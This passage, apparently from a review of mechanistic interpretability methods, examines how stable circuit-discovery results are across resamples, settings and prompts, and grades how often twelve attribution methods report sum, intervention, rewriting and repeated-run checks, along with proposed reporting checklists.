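The standard measure is the Jaccard index, the number of parts that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

If one run selects edges a, b, c and d, and another selects a, b, c and e, they share three of five distinct edges. Their Jaccard index is 0.6, even though three quarters of each circuit's edges also appear in the other.

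Large circuits overlap a good deal by chance. Two random circuits that each contain a fraction $p$ of a large network share about $p^2$ of its parts, and together they cover $2p - p^2$, so the expected index is about $p/(2-p)$:

| Share of the network in each circuit | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 70% | 0.54 |
| 90% | 0.82 |

A one-edge difference lowers the Jaccard index more for small circuits than for large ones. If two runs find circuits of equal size that each have one edge the other lacks, the index is 0.98 for circuits of 100 edges but only 0.71 for circuits of six. Unequal sizes also limit the index. Circuits of 10 and 28 edges cannot score above 0.36, even if the larger contains every edge of the smaller.

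### From single prompts to unstable circuits

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) treat a circuit as a statistical estimate and trace where its variation comes from. They first patched every edge of GPT-2 small exactly, prompt by prompt, on the Mary and John and greater-than tasks. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. Exact patching gives the same number every time, so this variation reflects real differences in how much the edge matters from prompt to prompt, not measurement error.

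The standard deviation of edge attribution patching scores often exceeded their mean. The scores generally varied less in absolute terms than the exact effects did, but their means were smaller by an even larger factor, so their ratio of standard deviation to mean was higher.

Averaging an edge's score over more prompts makes it vary less between runs. If the standard deviation across prompts is half the mean, an average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the standard error is 10%, and reducing it to 5% takes 400 prompts. Small errors can still change the circuit, because an edge just above the cut-off in one sample can fall just below it in the next.

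Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap resamples of each dataset, and also on newly generated and reworded prompts. Averaged over models and tasks, the Jaccard index was 0.56 for the bootstrap, 0.79 for new prompts and 0.80 for reworded ones. In the table, "error" is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's:

| Model and task | Bootstrap: overlap | Error | New prompts: overlap | Error |
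|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Mary and John | 0.67 | 11% | 0.88 | 3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Mary and John | 0.39 | 66% | 0.86 | 15% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, greater-than | 0.42 | 21% | 0.74 | 24% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, subject–verb agreement | 0.66 | 80% | 0.80 | 77% |

Méloux and colleagues conclude that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise, while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts. But a bootstrap resample is supposed to behave like a new dataset of the same size, so the two overlaps should be similar. On the Mary and John task, the errors also differ greatly, which suggests that the original datasets differed in size or content. In the last row, the circuits overlap fairly well, but their outputs differ from the model's on about four prompts in five, so a stable method can still find circuits that don't reproduce the model's behavior.

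Changing the settings affected the circuits even more. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of EAP-IG produced greater-than circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared three edges, for a Jaccard index of 0.086. For GPT-2 small on the same task, Méloux and colleagues varied many choices at once and collected 330 circuits. No edge appeared in all of them, and the most frequent one appeared in 91.5%. But only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, so the selection was far from random.

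One proposal is to report the average Jaccard index and the variation in circuit error over at least 100 bootstrap resamples, along with the effect of changing the settings and the corruption. It suggests an index of 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. A single threshold is hard to defend for circuits of all sizes. An eight-edge circuit falls below 0.8 if one edge is replaced by another (7/9 = 0.78), while two random circuits that each contain 90% of the network's edges pass.

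### Edges that change sign

A positive score means an edge helps the task and a negative score means it hinders the task, so a change of sign reverses the claim about that edge. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, computed EAP-IG scores on ten samples of the training prompts. In GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task, 9.1% of edges had positive scores in some samples and negative scores in others, as did 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions. The count excludes only edges whose average score is below one millionth, so many of the unstable edges may have very little effect.

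Nikankin and colleagues used the resamples to filter edges before building a circuit. If an edge's scores over ten bootstrap resamples have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, they keep it only if the whole interval

$$\mu \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{10}}$$

lies beyond a fixed threshold. This is more lenient than it looks. The spread of bootstrap averages already estimates the uncertainty of the average score, so dividing by $\sqrt{10}$ makes the interval about three times too narrow. With a threshold of zero, an edge with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 passes, although about one resample in six would give it a negative score if the scores follow a bell curve.

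On validation data, the filter improved CPR, the MIB score that is higher when a circuit performs better, for all six combinations of model and task. It worsened CMD, the distance from the full model's behaviour, for four of the six. On the Mary and John task in Qwen-2.5, CMD rose from 0.025 to 0.285. Nikankin and colleagues therefore used the filter only when optimizing for CPR. If a circuit is meant to match the model, an unstable sign is a poor reason to delete an edge, though it is a good reason to make no claim about what the edge does.

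### Two readings of low overlap

Low overlap between runs may mean that the method is unreliable, and that each run includes some edges by chance and misses some that matter. It may also mean that the network contains many subgraphs that do the task equally well, as one would expect of a model with backup heads, and that each run finds one of them.

When repeated runs find different circuits, performance tests can show whether the circuits are interchangeable or the method is at fault. Researchers can ablate everything outside each circuit and test it on held-out prompts, including prompts from the other runs, and compare it with random circuits of the same size. If all the circuits reproduce most of the model's behaviour about equally well, they are interchangeable for that task. Otherwise, the method is at fault.

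By this standard, the results of Méloux and colleagues are mixed. The two greater-than circuits that shared three edges each disagreed with the model on about 20% of prompts, which fits the second reading. The Llama circuits that got two thirds of the Mary and John prompts wrong fit the first reading.

### Many circuits for one copying task

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on a copying task. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten distractors and then the same five words again, and the model has to produce the target. The researchers sorted the words into four bands by their frequency in the training text and added a fifth condition that mixes the bands. For each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they ran ACDC three times per condition, drawing new prompts each time. This gave 75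 circuits.

In the largest model, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 for circuits from the same band and 0.366 for circuits from different bands, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. Only 21% to 27% of a band's edges appeared in all three runs. Yet circuits were about as accurate on another run's prompts from the same band as on their own, with a ratio between 0.990 and 1.017 depending on the model. In the four larger models, every circuit recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. This is strong evidence that many subgraphs are equally good for the same kind of input.

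The evidence across bands is more mixed. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits found with common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the rare-word circuits having more edges. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and in four of five models the common-word circuits transferred better than the rare-word ones.

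They also copied the residual stream at the final position from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted activation at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band. This shows that the bands represent the result in the same form, although two different mechanisms could still have produced that result.

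As a positive control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. Ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components in six of these models. In those six, the same tests found circuits that differed in function as well as structure. This makes the overall conclusion more convincing because it shows that the tests can detect separate mechanisms when they exist.

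The parts common to every run may not work as a circuit on their own. In the largest model, edge-level evaluation showed that the edges found in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. Adding the edges found in three or four conditions recovered almost all of the rest, so the common core needs other edges that can vary from run to run. Node-level evaluation would have hidden this, because it raised the core's accuracy by 85 percentage points and made it look nearly sufficient.

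The paper gives only weak evidence for its claim that edges specific to one band help the other bands almost as much as their own. In the largest model, adding these edges to the core raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others. But in all five models, the own-band gain equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit. The added edges therefore probably included everything outside the core, much of which several bands share.

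### Consistent circuits that are not specific

Circuits can also vary from prompt to prompt within a single dataset. Li and Subramani built a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task from the top 10% of nodes, for six tasks and five models. Their task circuit $S$ contains the nodes that appear in at least half of the single-prompt circuits $C_i$. They measure consistency by the average share of a single-prompt circuit that the task circuit covers:

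$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

To measure specificity, they ablate a task's own circuit and subtract the average damage done to that task by ablating the other five tasks' circuits. The difference is the specificity gap, in percentage points of accuracy:

| Nodes | Method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
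| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are consistent partly because they contain parts that every task needs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 nodes belonged to all six EAP-IG task circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. A method could pass a repeatability check by finding these general-purpose parts every time, without finding anything specific to the task.

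The neuron results show that a circuit with low consistency can still matter. Few neurons recur across prompts, but ablating the ones that do usually harms the intended task much more than ablating another task's neurons. In the Mary and John task, however, ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani found that sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B behaved much like neurons.

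In their comparison of methods, EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and MLP blocks for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. An overlap of 0.6 between repeated EAP-IG runs would therefore be hardly higher than the overlap between circuits for different tasks, even though it would be far above chance.

### The stability test in CircuitKIT

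*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a software library whose six standard tests include one for stability. In the paper's experiments, this test repeats discovery on three resamples of the data and averages the Jaccard index over pairs of the resulting circuits. It also computes the rank correlation of the scores, which does not depend on a cut-off. With EAP-IG on two tasks and six models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the average index was between 0.80 and 0.92.

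These numbers are less impressive than they look, because each circuit keeps 70% of the nodes. In Llama-3.2-1B that is 371 of 528, and two random sets of that size would have an expected overlap of 0.54. The lowest result, 0.80, came from this model on the greater-than task. At that overlap, two circuits share about 330 nodes and each has about 41 that the other lacks. The two sets of 157 excluded nodes have an overlap of only about 0.58, so the runs agree much less about which nodes the model can do without.

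Three resamples give only three pairs to compare, and Seth and colleagues acknowledge the limited statistical power. An optional seventh test measures how much the effect of a circuit-based intervention, such as pruning, varies across repeated discovery runs. The team has not yet applied this test to its own intervention studies, which each use a single seed.

### What to report

A paper should state how many resamples it used and how many prompts each contained. A hundred resamples are feasible for gradient-based methods on small models. Searches such as ACDC take far more compute. The copying study used about 736 GPU-hours to find its 75 circuits, including the time spent choosing cut-offs. When there are only a few runs, listing every pairwise overlap is better than giving only an average.

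Researchers who report the overlap between circuits from repeated runs should also report the circuit sizes, the overlap expected by chance, each circuit's performance on the same held-out prompts and, if possible, the overlap with a circuit for an unrelated task.

Sign agreement is most informative for the edges in the published circuit, because edges with negligible scores can dominate a value computed over the whole network. For each published edge, the paper can report the share of resamples in which the edge's score had the same sign as its average score.

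A paper should list the parts common to all runs and the parts found in most of them, and test each set as a circuit. If the majority set performs as well as the circuits from single runs, it is the better one to publish. If not, a table of how often each part appeared describes the result more accurately than any single diagram.

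## How often published methods report and pass these checks

Nobody seems to have done a field-wide count of how often circuit-discovery papers run these checks. Existing audits cover narrower questions, such as whether papers state their causal assumptions, so the best available evidence is a sample of named methods. The twelve methods below date from 2023 to 2026. They are not a random sample, so the figures apply only to them.

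### Coding rules

Most papers set no threshold for success, so the marks here are judgement calls:

| Check | Evidence that counts | Mark for a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Sum stated | a paper presents the sum of the scores as an identity | none, since stating it is enough |
| Residual measured | a published gap between the sum and its target | at most 5% on average before pruning |
| Interventions | scores compared with patching or ablation, or a test of the whole circuit | correlation of at least 0.9, or the model's own answer on at least 90% of prompts |
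| Rewritten weights | discovery repeated on a rewritten model with the same function | scores change by at most 0.1% of the total effect |
| Repeated runs | scores or circuits compared across prompts, samples or seeds | average Jaccard index of at least 0.8 |

A method passes only if it meets the criterion in every setting with published results. "Shortfall" means that the method missed the criterion in at least one setting or that the test covered only part of the claim. "Stated only" means that researchers describe the property or offer the tool but publish no measurement. "Not found" means that no test turned up, though an appendix, a code repository or another paper may contain one.

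### The twelve methods

A dagger marks a result from a paper published after the one that introduced the method. A dash marks a cell with too little evidence to assign a code.

| Method | Sum stated | Residual measured | Interventions | Rewritten weights | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | not found | not found | built in | not found | shortfall† |
| Edge attribution patching | not found | not found | shortfall† | not found | shortfall† |
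| EAP-IG | not found | not found | shortfall† | not found | shortfall† |
| AtP\* | not found | not found | shortfall | not found | not found |
| Sparse feature circuits | not found | not found | shortfall | not found | not found |
| Linear computation graphs | stated | shortfall | not found | not found | not found |
| Anthropic's attribution graphs | stated | stated only | shortfall | not found | not found |
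| circuit-tracer | stated | stated only | shortfall | not found | not found |
| RelP | stated | stated only | shortfall | not found | shortfall† |
| ADAG | stated | – | shortfall | – | – |
| CLT-Forge | not found | not found | stated only | not found | not found |
| *DifFRACT* | stated | shortfall | shortfall | not found | not found |

The sum is stated as an identity for six of the twelve methods, but only two have a published residual. Ten have some test by intervention, counting ACDC, whose scores are themselves patching results. For four methods, a later paper compares repeated runs. We found no test on rewritten weights for any of the twelve.

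There are no passes partly because the grading is strict, and one weak setting is enough for a shortfall. If each method were graded on its best setting, RelP would pass the comparison with interventions, because its correlation with exact patching reached 0.99 for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 small. EAP-IG would pass on repeated runs, with an overlap of up to 0.92. A looser residual threshold would change less. Even at 10%, *DifFRACT* would fall short because of its much larger residuals on the two other image generators.

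Some methods fall short because they were only partly tested, not because their results were poor. Ge and colleagues, who introduced linear computation graphs, measured how much of an activation a pruned graph still explained. Deliberate pruning and any bookkeeping error both affect that figure, so it can't show whether the full sum was correct. Kramár and colleagues tested how well AtP\* ranks nodes but not whether its effect sizes are right. Marks and colleagues build sparse feature circuits from sparse autoencoder features and test single features by ablation. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, found no statement of the token position at which Marks and colleagues measured the effects.

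Case studies are also partial tests. Hanna and colleagues used circuit-tracer to repeat the Dallas example on Gemma-2-2B. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and the California features from another prompt by 10, in layers 16 to 21. The most likely answer changed from "Austin" (44%) to "Sacramento" (30%). This supports the labels on the two groups of features, but it doesn't show whether any edge weight predicts the size of an effect. Arora and colleagues likewise steer whole clusters of neurons in ADAG. In CLT-Forge, Draye and colleagues let users run interventions through circuit-tracer but evaluate their own graphs with completeness and replacement scores.

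A successful case study also needs a control, because steering any features related to a concept may change the output. *DifFRACT* includes a good one. Image generators often paint objects in their usual color even when the prompt requests another, such as a white stop sign. The experiment suppressed a feature for red together with three companion features, and varied only how the researchers had chosen the companions. An annotator who didn't know the condition judged 240 images for each method:

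| Choice of companions | Requested color | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature alone | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Features often active with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Features from the attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The difference in color between the last two rows was not statistically significant, so the graph's main advantage was that it damaged fewer objects. Without the co-activation row, readers would have credited the graph with an improvement that a much simpler method nearly matched.

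### Cost, habit and tools

Computing time does not explain why residuals are rarer than interventions. Building and testing one graph in *DifFRACT* took a median of 40 minutes on an H100, a high-end processor for AI work, including the ablation tests. The sum check only adds up numbers that the tracing has already produced. A test on rewritten weights is also practical for gradient-based methods because it takes one more discovery run, although preparing the rewritten model takes some care.

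Compute is an obstacle to repeated runs in some cases. At 40 minutes each, 100 graphs for one target would take about 67 GPU-hours. Retraining the transcoders takes more. Draye and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours, so five training runs would take 680 GPU-hours. But EAP-IG on a small model takes little enough compute to allow 100 resamples, and the first resampling results in the sample still came from later papers.

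Habit seems to explain this better. The methods that grew out of activation patching kept its main test of changing something and measuring the result. None of the five oldest methods in the table has a stated sum. Most of the methods that have one use linear graphs of features or the conservation rules of relevance propagation, where the sum is part of the derivation. CLT-Forge is an exception, but it uses circuit-tracer for attribution.

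Research on conservation has also developed largely apart from circuit discovery. Sarpong and Commey use a corpus of 105 works to compare methods for attributing a prediction to its inputs, and they treat mechanistic interpretability only as a boundary case. A researcher who learned circuit discovery from the patching literature could easily miss the idea that scores should have a total that can be checked.

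Users of a published graph depend on the code and its thresholds as well as the equation, as the residuals in *DifFRACT* show, so an identity is worth measuring even after it has been derived. Researchers may still see no point in measuring it, because any residual would reflect the implementation, which is not the subject of their paper.

### What the software computes by default

Existing software probably reinforces these habits. The package documentation for version 0.5.0 of circuit-tracer, the library by Hanna and colleagues, describes a pipeline of three steps: attribution, writing the graph files and starting a viewer. The defaults are:

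| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Output tokens to explain | the most likely ones, up to 10 tokens or 95% of the probability |
| Features included | at most 7,500 |
| Nodes kept after pruning | enough to cover 80% of the influence |
| Edges kept after pruning | enough to cover 98% of the influence |
| Numerical precision | whatever the model uses |

The circuit-tracer documentation lists no step that adds up a node's inputs, compares a graph with ablations or repeats the attribution on other prompts. Users can run interventions, but they have to choose the features and the new values themselves. The package page also names a different code repository from the one in its citation, so the original project's defaults may differ. In an example in the library's paper, edges cover 95% of the influence instead of 98%. Two people who report using "circuit-tracer with standard settings" may therefore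 have different graphs.

Adding a sum check to such a library would be fairly easy. The library already calculates the edges from features, embeddings and error nodes, and would also need each target's preactivation and the constant that collects the biases. For an accurate check, the user would have to raise the limit on features above the number active on the prompt, load the model in 32-bit precision and take the sum before pruning. If the library printed the residual with every graph, the check would become routine without any effort from users.

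*DifFRACT* computes the residual once for the graph after thresholding and again after pruning. CircuitKIT's standard tests include one for stability. These examples suggest that checks are missing more because of how the software is designed than because they are technically difficult.

Papers can also report a convenient score in place of a more basic one. Draye and colleagues report a high completeness score for their graphs, but this score uses each edge's share of the total and does not compare the total with the preactivation. A program with a missing bias could therefore produce the same score.

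### Audits of reporting practice

Three publications from 2026 examine how well papers in the field report their evidence. Each shows a problem with the evidence behind the table, though none counts how often papers report the five checks.

One audit examined whether papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. A paper might report that a circuit recovers most of the model's performance and conclude that the model uses that circuit. That conclusion also requires assumptions, such as that the patch did not activate a normally dormant parallel pathway. In the first stage, a single coder selected and read ten papers. The second stage covered 30 papers and used two human coders. The coders found no paper with a dedicated section on such assumptions. Under a strict rule, they judged that 19 of the 30 papers used a validation score in place of the assumptions. The count was 26 under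 a permissive rule.

The figure of zero out of 30 is weak evidence, because the coders in the second stage read only abstracts and basic information about the papers. An abstract would rarely reveal whether the main text has a section on assumptions. The coders also agreed only modestly. Their kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 on whether it substituted a validation score.

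The results differed by type of paper, although the groups are small. Under the strict rule, two of seven activation-patching papers gave a score in place of assumptions, compared with all six papers on sparse autoencoders. The audit attributes this difference to the many published warnings about how patching can mislead. If that is right, criticism of a method changes what its users report.

Noël examines which token researchers choose when they ablate a sparse autoencoder feature, a smaller choice that papers often leave out. A feature is active at many tokens, and researchers usually ablate it where it is most active. Because the autoencoder determines which token that is, two autoencoders for the same model can lead researchers to measure the same feature at different tokens.

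To find out how much the choice of token matters, Noël trained six autoencoders from the same starting weights, with one difference in training for each. On Gemma-2-2B, pairs of autoencoders agreed on the most active token for only 13.9% of features on average. Disagreement between autoencoders about particular features appeared to account for 7.6% of the variance in measured effects, but this share fell to practically zero when all six were measured at the same token. On Gemma-3-1B, the share fell from 11.9% to 2.4%, or to 6.3% under a different rule for choosing the common token.

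Accounting for the size of the intervention can also reverse a conclusion. In one comparison, a group of rarely active features had 0.68 times the effect of a control group, but 1.69 times the effect after Noël divided each effect by the size of the change to the residual stream.

Noël then read the methods sections of five papers that ablate single features. Four did not state the token position, and the fifth used one chosen token, so Noël's conclusion that none of the five reports the position is slightly too strong. The sample is small and mostly concerns feature dictionaries, and its only overlap with the table of twelve methods is sparse feature circuits. Noël stresses that the reading covers only what the papers report, not what the researchers did, and mentions omitting the same detail from an earlier draft.

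The finding still affects how to read the interventions column. An attribution graph in *DifFRACT* explains a feature at one position and one denoising step, but the case studies change features at every position and usually at every step. A successful case study therefore supports a feature's general role more than the particular edge in the graph. The pairwise ablations described earlier match the graph more closely because they change a feature at the position where it appears.

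### A proposal for continuous review

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, ACL 2026) proposes a system of review that continues after publication. It begins with two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how small networks learn group operations, a kind of generalized arithmetic. A third study later found that both were partly right but that their methods had made the results impossible to compare.

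The proposed platform would hold replications, negative results and short criticisms next to the claims they concern. Users would debate guidelines there and revise them as evidence accumulated. The platform would also record which claims depend on which others, so that a failed assumption could trigger a warning for every claim that depends on it.

In the table of methods, all four results on repeated runs came from later papers, so someone who reads only the original description of ACDC or EAP-IG will miss them. Lan and colleagues give another example from the Mary and John circuit. A researcher retested the circuit with a stricter method, causal scrubbing, and recovered only fractions of the original logit difference, but reported this in a LessWrong forum comment that few readers of the original paper would find.

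Lan and colleagues also built a small audit tool that uses a language model to judge whether a written explanation of a circuit provides clear evidence on each of ten points. In their demonstration, a toy explanation of the Mary and John circuit satisfied eight points. It lacked clear evidence of testing several random seeds and of trying other choices when two components tied during pruning.

This tool checks only what is reported, so it could accept a false statement that a circuit is stable and would miss a correct result in an unlinked code repository. Lan and colleagues demonstrate it on a single toy explanation and give no error rate. The platform is still a proposal, and they acknowledge that it would need many active users. For the first two checks, a program that adds up the raw scores would be more reliable because it would not have to judge wording.

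### Reporting checklists

The three publications each recommend what papers should report. In the table, "optional" means that a researcher can satisfy the requirement with the check or in some other way:

| Checklist | Sum stated | Residual measured | Interventions | Rewritten weights | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol from the audit of causal claims | no | no | optional | no | no |
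| Noël | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Lan and colleagues | no | no | yes | no | yes |

Under the protocol for causal claims, a paper should state whether its claim is causal, name the strategy that supports the claim, list the assumptions in a numbered section, address how each could fail, and explain how the conclusions would then change. For each assumption, the researcher may run a direct test or a sensitivity analysis, or just state what finding would count against it. A paper could therefore follow the whole protocol without running any of the five checks.

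Noël recommends four items for papers that ablate features:

1. Report the token position and the number of positions per feature.
2. Divide the effect by the size of the intervention.
3. Leave out special tokens, such as the start-of-text marker, before pooling results, and confirm that the autoencoder explains the expected share of the variance.
4. Give the range of results across different training choices.

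The third item is an example of an easy test that catches a large error. Including the start-of-text position changed the measured explained variance of one public autoencoder from 0.863 to −3.5. The table counts the fourth item as repeated runs, although its runs vary the dictionary's training instead of the prompts.

The ten-point audit tool by Lan and colleagues includes ablation or patching, held-out data, comparison with null baselines and stability across random seeds. Their longer list of guidelines also includes repeating the analysis on a model with randomized weights. This differs from the rewriting test because randomizing the weights destroys what the model has learned, so a good method should then find a different circuit or none.

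Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind input attribution scores, including the baseline, the path and the conservation rule. For a circuit, the conservation rule would be the quantity that the scores should add up to. Readers also need the measured gap between that quantity and the sum of the scores to check how closely the rule holds.

Lan and colleagues discuss the objection that the field is changing too fast for standards. They answer that general techniques such as activation patching are likely to last even if particular tools do not. The objection is a stronger argument against fixed pass marks than against reporting. Nobody knows how much overlap between repeated circuits is enough, and the 0.8 in the coding rules could reasonably be higher or lower. But checks that a sum balances will still apply when the methods change.

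All three checklists in the table leave a gap that a paper could fill by reporting two more results. These are the residual before pruning, along with the quantity it is divided by, and the largest change in any score after an exact rewriting of the weights. Both would fit in one sentence.
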